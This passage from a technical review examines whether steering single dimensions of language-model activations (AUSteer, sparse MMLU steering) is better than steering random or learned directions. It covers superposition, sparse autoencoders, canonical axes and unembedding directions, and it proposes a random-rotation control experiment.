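*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) provides separate evidence that part of a steering vector can produce most of its benefit. The researchers split the vectors for selected attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B into two components. One component alone gave 88% of the full vector's benefit on the target test, with only 21% of the damage to the model's general usefulness. But they split the vectors by direction, and each component can involve many dimensions, so they could leave out the harmful part of a vector even if it didn't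 line up with individual dimensions.

Feng and colleagues also tried shrinking unhelpful dimensions instead of strengthening useful ones. They ranked the dimensions by score and shrank the lowest-ranked ones, varying how many they shrank and by what factor.

| Method on LLaMA2-7B-Chat | BoolQ | COPA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 70.52 | 70.80 | 50.91 |
| Shrinking low-scoring dimensions | 73.36 | 71.60 | 53.12 |
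| AUSteer | 75.57 | 82.80 | 53.28 |

AUSteer did better on all three tasks, although its lead on WinoGrande is only two questions out of 1,267. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that models make predictions mainly by promoting tokens. The comparison can't show that, because the two methods change different dimensions by very different amounts. A low score means only that a dimension doesn't separate correct from wrong answers, so shrinking it may not remove anything harmful. AUSteer also reverses the sign of some dimensions, which isn't promotion in any ordinary sense. A better test would strengthen and weaken the same dimensions by equal amounts.

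### Why a consistent difference is not a causal effect

Feng and colleagues argue that AUSteer's score also reflects a dimension's causal effect on the output. But as noted earlier, a dimension can be more active on correct answers and still favour a wrong one. Their formula for the change in the logits within one pair is

Δo ≈ (∂o/∂xᵢ) mᵢ

The score uses only the sign of mᵢ. It leaves out the derivative, which determines whether raising the activation favours the correct answer.

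Let D be the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a wrong one, and let dᵢ be the derivative of D with respect to xᵢ. AUSteer changes xᵢ by γᵢxᵢ, so for small changes

change in D ≈ γᵢ xᵢ dᵢ

If γᵢ is positive, steering helps when xᵢ and dᵢ have the same sign and hurts when their signs differ. For example, if γᵢ is 8, xᵢ is 0.5 and dᵢ is −0.3, D falls by 1.2, which makes the correct answer about 3.3 times less likely relative to the wrong one. This can happen even if xᵢ was higher for the correct answer in every pair. Similarly, some neurons are most active before a year but make years less likely.

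The contrastive pairs are also a problem because each text already includes an answer, so the logits at its last token predict what comes after that answer. If AUSteer takes its activations there, Δo isn't the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits that decides how the model will answer a new question. The score then measures how a dimension responds to an answer already in the input, and the dimension may play a different role when the model has only the question.

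Feng and colleagues' empirical evidence for their argument is the ablation described above, in which steering the dimensions AUSteer chose worked better than steering random dimensions or those SADI chose. This shows that the score finds useful dimensions, but it doesn't show that they act in the way the formula suggests.

Consistent activation differences can still indicate how well steering will work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering with a whole vector works more reliably when the activation differences of individual pairs point in similar directions. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found, across several model families, that simple measures of how well activations separate two kinds of text strongly predict how well steering works. The paper calls this evidence correlational and notes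 that an unknown factor could cause both the separation and the steering success.

One can also include the derivative directly by using the product xᵢdᵢ, known as a gradient attribution, which equals the estimated effect of AUSteer's update divided by γᵢ. Calculating it requires a backward pass through the model, which AUSteer avoids. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that autoencoder features in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2 chosen by gradient attribution generally had much larger steering effects than those chosen because their activations correlated with a concept. This is partly a result of the experimental setup, since the researchers measured the effects on classifiers whose gradients they had used to choose the features.

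Attribution can also find influential neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used it to pick neuron 8079 in layer 23 for prompts whose answer is a state capital, such as "Austin". Multiplying this neuron's value alone by factors between 0 and 2 changed the top answer from the capital to the state, here "Texas", in most examples. AUSteer typically multiplies its selected activations by much larger factors, and a derivative predicts the effects of such large changes poorly. One could still check whether most of AUSteer's selected dimensions push towards the correct answer at first by calculating γᵢxᵢdᵢ for each, which would take little compute.

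### Choosing dimensions by size

In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) use a simpler criterion. They select the residual dimensions with the largest activations on questions about a subject, without comparing correct and wrong answers. For each question and layer, they average a dimension's activation over all tokens and take the absolute value. They then average these values over questions and layers. The subjects come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. For each subject, they use 50 questions to choose dimensions and another 50 to test those dimensions.

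They first measured how much single dimensions matter by setting each one to zero in every layer. The table shows average accuracy after removing the dimension that caused the largest drop in each subject, the second-largest drop and so on.

| Dimension removed | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.53% | 73.30% |
| Largest drop | 41.97% | 21.97% |
| Second-largest | 46.81% | 38.67% |
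| Fifth-largest | 50.71% | 63.44% |
| Tenth-largest | 52.39% | 68.98% |
| Hundredth-largest | 54.25% | 71.97% |

The largest average drop, 51.3 points in Qwen3-8B, left the model's accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model had probably stopped giving answers in the required form, which suggests general damage rather than a loss of knowledge about one subject.

Roh and colleagues ranked these dimensions on the same 50 questions they used to measure the drops, and each question is worth 2 points, so some of the smaller drops are likely to be noise, but the largest are real. When they instead ranked dimensions by size on the other 50 questions, removing the top-ranked dimension lowered accuracy by 11.4 points in Gemma-2-2B and 37.6 in Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-8B, removing the second lowered accuracy by 49.9 points, but removing the fifth lowered it by only 0.2.

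The selected "domain-critical dimensions" are less specific to a subject than their name suggests. In Gemma-2-2B, 8 of the 10 highest-ranked dimensions for high school biology are also among the 10 highest for high school mathematics. One of the eight, dimension 535, has a value of 932 at the marker that starts every text but no more than about 15 at any other token in the published examples. Its rank therefore depends heavily on a massive activation that is the same for every question.

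To find out what the dimensions represent, Roh and colleagues listed the tokens at which each one had its highest values:

- Dimension 334 is high at words that name the subject or topic, such as "biology", "mathematics" and "Krebs".
- Dimension 1046 is high at numbers and mathematical symbols in mathematics questions.
- Dimension 2106 is high at biological terms such as "ATP" and "phosphorylation". In the biology questions, 73% of its 100 most activating tokens were biological terms.

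These patterns are clear, but the list for dimension 1046 is harder to interpret. In a question about the area of a triangle, its average value across layers was negative at every token except a digit "2", where it was only 0.4. Its high rank probably comes from large negative values at other tokens. If so, the numbers in its list are the tokens where it is closest to zero.

Roh and colleagues then used the selected dimensions for steering. They subtracted the mean activation on questions the model had answered wrongly from the mean on those it had answered correctly, then added a multiple of the difference to the residual stream, but only in the 100 to 500 largest dimensions. On Gemma-2-2B, this raised average accuracy by 3.09 points, compared with 1.51 for adding the whole vector. It did better in 34 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 18.

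Both figures are for the best setting in each subject, chosen on the same 50 questions used to report the result. Whole-vector steering had 10 settings, one for each strength. The sparse method had 50, because it combined each strength with five different numbers of dimensions, so it had more chances to score well by luck. Roh and colleagues also report the gains with the number of dimensions fixed for all subjects, which largely removes this advantage.

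| Dimensions steered in Gemma-2-2B | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.47 |
| 200 | 1.61 |
| 300 | 1.86 |
| 400 | 1.86 |
| 500 | 2.07 |
| All 2,304 | 1.51 |
| Best of the five smaller sizes for each subject | 3.09 |

With 100 dimensions, the sparse method is slightly behind whole-vector steering. With 500, it leads by 0.56 points, or about 16 of the 2,850 test questions. About two-thirds of the original 1.58-point lead therefore comes from choosing the number of dimensions separately for each subject.

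Even the gain from whole-vector steering may be partly luck. If a setting changes two of the 50 answers at random, the standard deviation of its effect on accuracy is 2.8 points, and picking the best of 10 settings makes some of this noise look like a gain. The sparse method also had the higher average in four other models, by 0.95 to 1.93 points, but those results use the best setting for each subject too. The MMLU experiments didn't test steering random sets of dimensions, so they can't show that large dimensions are better to steer than others.

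The gain in Gemma-2-2B keeps rising up to 500 dimensions, more than a fifth of the total, whereas AUSteer had lost most of its benefit on COPA by then. The two methods differ in how they choose dimensions, where they intervene and how strongly, so neither result gives a general rule for how many dimensions to steer.

The token lists from Roh and colleagues also can't explain why their steering works, because they show what a dimension responds to, not which tokens it promotes. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found that these two roles rarely coincide in autoencoder features from Gemma 2. One feature in layer 8 activated strongly on the word "primary". Amplifying it slightly had no visible effect, but amplifying it a lot made the model repeat "school", as though "primary" were the previous word. Keeping only features that promoted their own listed tokens improved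 steering scores two- to threefold. Raising dimension 2106 might similarly make Gemma-2-2B continue as though "ATP" were the previous word, rather than make "ATP" more likely as the next word.

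## Whether single dimensions are better units than other directions

The main objection to the token explanation is that almost any set of axes would produce distinct token distributions. When Feng and colleagues steered dimensions 44 and 84, the two produced different token distributions, but two dimensions of a rotated head would do so too.

The four-token example shows this. The table compares dimensions A and B with the two axes produced by rotating them 45 degrees. All four tokens start with a probability of 0.25.

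| Axis raised by 1 | Column | yes | no | the | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1, 0, 0) | 0.757 | 0.038 | 0.102 | 0.102 |
| B | (0, 0, 2, −1) | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.757 | 0.038 |
| Between A and B | (1.41, −0.71, 1.41, −0.71) | 0.446 | 0.054 | 0.446 | 0.054 |
| Between A and −B | (1.41, −0.71, −1.41, 0.71) | 0.598 | 0.072 | 0.035 | 0.295 |

Someone who saw only the rotated axes could report that one controls "yes" and "the", while the other controls "yes" and "blue". These axes are also clearly distinct, since the KL divergence between their outputs is 0.89, compared with 1.37 for A and B. Distinctness alone is therefore not evidence that a dimension is specialised. Evidence of specialisation would require single dimensions to have more recognisable token sets, or more concentrated effects, than random directions through the same block.

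### Why single dimensions may mix features

Feng and colleagues describe each dimension of a block as indicating a different feature. The superposition hypothesis predicts otherwise. It holds that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write this as

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

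where x is the activation vector, the vectors f are the features' directions and the numbers a show how active each feature is. There are many more features than dimensions, but most of them are inactive on any given text. This matters because the directions can't all be perpendicular, so active features interfere with one another. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, explain that superposition helps a model only if features are active rarely enough to keep this interference small.

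Suppose a model fits three features into two dimensions by spacing them 120 degrees apart, in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Later layers read a feature by taking the dot product of the activation vector with its direction. Raising the first dimension by 1 then raises the first feature's reading by 1 and lowers the other two by 0.5 each. Raising the second dimension doesn't change the first reading, but raises the second and lowers the third. Rotating the axes can align one of them with a feature, but two axes can't give each of the three features its own axis.

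In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, a feature with a random direction has a component of about 1/64 along each axis. Raising one dimension therefore slightly shifts the readings of very many features, and that dimension's token list should mix their tokens. Moving along a random direction would do the same. Superposition is a reason to doubt that either kind of direction is a good unit, but we can't predict from it which is better, because training could have turned some features partly towards the axes.

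### Interpretability scores

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to recover the features' directions. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, the autoencoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers c and then rebuilds x from them:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of M is the direction of one learned feature. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of c. The penalty pushes most entries to zero, so the autoencoder represents each text with a few features.

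Cunningham and colleagues compared these features with single dimensions, random directions, principal components and independent components. Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Independent components are directions along which the distribution of activations is as far from normal as possible. They took 150 units of each kind from the residual stream. For each unit, GPT-4 read five text fragments that strongly activated it and wrote an explanation. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the unit's activations on other fragments. The unit's score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

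Single residual dimensions were no more interpretable than random directions. The autoencoder features scored much higher than the rest in early layers, but were about level with independent components by layer 4 and barely ahead in the last layer.

One feature was active on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the logit of "s", as in "let's". The residual dimension that best represented apostrophes responded to other tokens at moderate and low values. The feature's effect on a recognisable token came from a direction that didn't match any single dimension.

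*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first released in 2024, used Claude 3 Opus to explain 100 random autoencoder features and 100 random neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet. The features were significantly more interpretable on average than the neurons, which typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

These scores measure how well a description predicts a unit's activity, not which tokens the unit promotes. Korznikov and colleagues also found that the scores do not reliably show whether an autoencoder has recovered a model's real features. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When all features were equally common, one popular type of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features.

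They then trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with some parts frozen at random values or kept close to them. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. On a test of editing facts, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72, respectively. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This still allows some learning, since the component perpendicular to the starting point can be up to 60% as long as the whole vector. Even so, the result shows why a high score means little unless it is compared with a random baseline.

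### Tests that intervene on the model

Single dimensions do better in more recent comparisons, which change the activations instead of describing them. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different units isolate one step of a calculation. For example, the model receives "17 + 25", which requires carrying a 1, and "30 + 47", which doesn't. The researchers copy the units that supposedly represent the carried digit from the second run into the first. If these are the right units, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

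The table shows how often such swaps had the predicted result, averaged over layers and test sets. The other two columns for each model come from multiple-choice science questions, where the researchers swapped either the answer or its position in the list.

| Units | Llama-3.1: answer | Llama-3.1: position | Llama-3.1: carry | Gemma-2: answer | Gemma-2: position | Gemma-2: carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
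| Directions trained for the task | 88% | 74% | 54% | 88% | 76% | 31% |
| Single dimensions | 85% | 69% | 47% | 82% | 63% | 33% |
| Principal components | 84% | 72% | 37% | 78% | 64% | 32% |
| Autoencoder features | 74% | 55% | 38% | 70% | 54% | 32% |

Single dimensions matched or beat autoencoder features in every column and were roughly level with principal components. Directions trained for the task scored highest in five of the six columns. For each variable, Mueller and colleagues trained a mask to select which dimensions to swap. The mask could select any number of them, so the results describe sets of dimensions rather than individual ones. They also didn't test randomly rotated axes, which might have done as well as the original ones with their own trained mask.

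The best units may not be directions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods using nonlinear functions substantially improved results on the same benchmark.

Steering results don't clearly favour autoencoder features either. *Steering Large Language Model Activations in Sparse Spaces* (Bayat, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2025) reports that steering Gemma 2 models through these features works about as well as ordinary steering, though they are easier to interpret and combine. AUSteer's lead over STA on Gemma2-9B also suggests that autoencoder features don't steer better, but the two methods differ in much more than their units.

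### Original axes against rotated ones

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared residual dimensions directly with randomly rotated axes. They studied 12 models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. If the axes were arbitrary, a random rotation should make no difference to how well single dimensions match something outside the model, such as the dimensions of another model or a linguistic property.

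To test this, they recorded two models' activations on 627 sentences. They used some of the sentences to match each dimension of one model with the most strongly correlated dimension of the other, then measured the correlation between matched dimensions on the rest. They repeated the procedure after rotating one model's axes at random. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with rotated ones. The difference was small, but the original axes gave the higher correlation in all 12 pairs of models.

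Similar gaps appeared when dimensions were matched to brain scans of people reading the sentences, and to properties such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is. For the linguistic properties, the original axes led by 0.02 to 0.05 on average.

De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the best match, and it matched better than the original axes in every model on every target. One shared rotation worked about as well for all 16 linguistic tasks as a separate rotation for each. This suggests that a better set of axes exists for these properties and that training doesn't produce it. They call the original axes "partially canonical".

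Outlier dimensions could account for part of the gap, even if the ordinary dimensions have no special role. A random rotation spreads the outliers' large variation over every axis, where it can obscure weaker signals. This kind of distortion is a realistic concern because De Varda and colleagues had to leave out the first token of each sentence, whose extreme activations inflated their results.

The gap is mostly learned. In pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed and the order of their training data, it averaged 0.003 before training and 0.014 at the end. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam may cause the gap, or that some residual dimensions may receive most of their input from a few neurons and so take on those neurons' roles.

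McCann (2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*. Across nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70M, an autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant guess would. When a rotation fitted between the two copies was applied first, the autoencoder worked almost as well as on the copy it was trained on. McCann found that this rotation was statistically indistinguishable from a random one.

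One of McCann's tests measures how far R is from the identity matrix I, which would leave every axis in place. For a rotation in n dimensions, the squared distance is

‖R − I‖² = 2n − 2 tr(R)

where tr(R) is the sum of the diagonal entries. A random rotation has a trace close to zero, so with Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions the distance should be about √1024, or 32, and McCann's measurements agree to within 0.1%. But suppose the second copy had exactly the same dimensions in a different order, with none in its original place. The trace would then be exactly zero and the distance also 32. McCann's other test looks at the eigenvalues of R, which lie on a circle. It is a weak check too, because a large random reordering spreads them almost evenly as well.

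De Varda and colleagues match each dimension to the one that fits it best, so reordering the dimensions doesn't affect their result. The two findings are compatible if separately trained models differ mostly by a rotation, with a slight tendency for some dimensions to recur in new positions. This rotation would be more than a reordering, which fits the earlier finding by Theus and colleagues that reordering alone often wasn't enough to blend two models smoothly.

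The evidence from de Varda and colleagues is encouraging for the token explanation but indirect, because it concerns what residual dimensions respond to rather than which tokens they promote. It also doesn't cover the dimensions inside attention heads.

### The case for neurons

The strongest evidence for treating a model's own axes as units comes from neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues measured how few units a model needs for subject–verb agreement. They gave Llama 3.1 8B phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars" and scored its output as the logit of "have" minus the logit of "has". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of phrases to rank units by their estimated effect on this score and 40 other pairs to test the ranking.

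To test the top-ranked units, the researchers keep them and replace all other units of that kind with their average activations. If the difference between the logits remains, the top-ranked units are enough for the task. The researchers also remove only the top-ranked units to see whether the difference disappears.

Sets of neurons could perform as well as sets of feed-forward output dimensions while being about 100 times smaller. With a better ranking method, about 200 neurons were nearly enough to reproduce the model's behaviour, making them comparable to autoencoder features. The same pattern held in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

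This is good evidence that single neurons are better units than other directions, but it counts against the feed-forward output dimensions that Feng and colleagues steer. The difference probably arises because the nonlinearity fixes the neurons' axes but not the output's. The comparison also doesn't cover the dimensions of individual attention heads, because its attention units are entries of the layer's output, after the output matrix has mixed the heads.

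The vocabulary channels that Avrahamy and colleagues found suggest that even a neuron may not be the best direction for isolating one token set.

Researchers have found that steering vectors can keep much of their effect after losing most of their coordinates. Without a comparison with rotated axes, this shows only that a few coordinates can be enough to produce much of the effect.

### Axes chosen by their relation to the output

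One can also choose axes by how the unembedding matrix acts on them. Rotating the model's residual stream rotates these axes with it, so they don't depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

The singular directions of the unembedding matrix, ordered by how much it amplifies them, are one such set. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested how much the least amplified directions matter in ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models. On 1,024 texts, Xu replaced the hidden vector's component along the weakest 5% of directions with its average value. As a control, Xu made the same replacement in eight random subspaces of the same size, then rescaled each change to the same length.

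The change along the weakest directions moved the logits less than the random changes did. Yet in every model, its average effect on the predicted probabilities, measured by KL divergence, was several times as large, and so was the increase in prediction loss. A tenth of the texts accounted for most of the extra loss.

Competition between tokens explains how this can happen. After "She poured the milk into the", a model might assign equal probability to "cup" and "glass" and very little to almost everything else. Slightly raising the logit of "cup" and lowering that of "glass" makes "cup" the most likely token, although only 2 of tens of thousands of logits have changed. Changing the logits of two implausible tokens by the same amount has almost no effect on the output distribution. Xu found that the weakest directions carry a large share of the difference between the two leading candidates.

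Sorting the vocabulary by logit change treats every token equally, so a direction that determines whether the model outputs "cup" or "glass" may have an unremarkable token list. Vocabulary kurtosis has the same limitation. Confidence neurons write mostly to weakly amplified directions, so their direct effect on the logits is small, but it could still matter when two tokens have similar logits.

Xu's experiment shows that certain directions matter more than random ones of equal length, which no one has shown for head dimensions. The result held after Xu removed the 16 dimensions with the largest values or variance, so it doesn't depend on outliers. But the experiment doesn't establish that single singular directions are good units, because the weakest 5% in Llama-3.1-8B is a group of about 205 directions.

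In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) starts from the unembedding row of the token the model predicts. Guda removes this direction from the residual vectors of many prompts, then finds the few directions along which the remainders vary most, then the next few, and so on. The directions therefore depend on the predictions and the set of prompts.

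Guda tested what these directions do by applying a fixed random rotation within one group at a time, at every step of text generation, about 70% of the way through the model. Rotating the first group made the text depart from the original after 1.2 tokens on average, compared with 22.9 tokens for a random 12-dimensional subspace. It also changed the kind of response in 42.3% of cases, compared with 1.5% for the random subspace.

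This comparison is less even than Xu's because the first group contains, by construction, the directions of greatest variation. Twelve random directions out of 4,096 would hold only about 0.3% of a typical vector's squared length, so scrambling the first group changes the residual vector much more. The experiment shows that high-variance directions strongly affect what the model writes next, but it doesn't show that they would have a larger effect than random directions if both changes were of equal length.

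### The missing control

The natural test for the head that Feng and colleagues studied is to repeat their sweep along random directions. Their random baseline for AUSteer used other single dimensions, as did Macocco and colleagues' baseline for outliers. Such baselines show whether the choice of dimension matters, but not whether single dimensions are better units than other directions.

Let x be the head's 128 activations. To steer along a direction q of length 1, one replaces x with

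x + γ(q · x)q

where γ sets the strength. If q is 1 at position 84 and 0 elsewhere, this multiplies dimension 84 by 1 + γ and leaves the rest alone. For the control, one would draw a random rotation of the 128 axes, steer along 32 of the resulting directions in turn, and repeat this for perhaps 20 rotations. This takes 20 times as much compute as the original sweep and needs no change to the model's weights.

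It is easy to work out what to look for when the changes are small. Let d hold the slopes of the logit gap between the correct and the wrong answer with respect to the 128 activations. Steering along q changes the gap by about

γ(q · x)(q · d)

Adding this up over any 128 perpendicular directions gives the same total, γ(x · d), so the average effect over a full sweep can't show whether single dimensions are special. But the effects can be distributed more unevenly across some sets of directions than others.

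In the ideal case for the token explanation, the head's dimensions would work independently, so that xᵢdⱼ averages to zero over the questions for any two different dimensions i and j. The standard deviation of the effects would then be about 8 times (√(130/2)) as large for single dimensions as for random directions. If single dimensions are no better than random directions, the ratio should be close to 1. A sweep over 32 directions could easily distinguish these two cases, provided the researchers record the logit gaps as well as the accuracy, which is much noisier.

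A large ratio could still come from a few dimensions with unusually large activations, since the same γ changes those more. A second sweep should therefore adjust γ for each direction so that the average change in the residual stream has the same length across directions.

Splitting the BoolQ questions in half, as suggested earlier, would make it possible to choose the best of 32 directions on one half and score it on the other, for the original dimensions and for each of the 20 rotations. If the best original dimension scored higher than the best direction from every rotation, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 21.

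| Result on the new questions | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Single dimensions and random directions have similar effects | Heterogeneity is a general property of directions, and the head's dimensions are a convenient but arbitrary set |
| Single dimensions do better, but only without matching the size of the change | The advantage comes from a few large activations |
| Single dimensions do better even when the changes are equally large | Training has partly lined up useful functions with the head's axes |
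| Random directions do better | Steering only single dimensions gives up some of the possible benefit |
| Neither kind keeps its gain | The original gain came mostly from choosing the best of many results |

It would also help to include a direction fitted to the first half of the questions, such as the average difference between activations on correct and wrong answers. If head axes resemble the residual axes that de Varda and colleagues studied, single dimensions should fall between random directions and the fitted direction, probably closer to the random ones.

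If steering single dimensions worked clearly better than steering rotated directions, that would support the practice, but it wouldn't confirm the token explanation, because the gain might come through later layers. To test that explanation, researchers would also need to compare the token lists of the 128 dimensions with those of the rotated directions, to see which have higher vocabulary kurtosis and which predict the measured changes in the logit gap. The lists depend only on the model's weights, so researchers could calculate them before running any questions.
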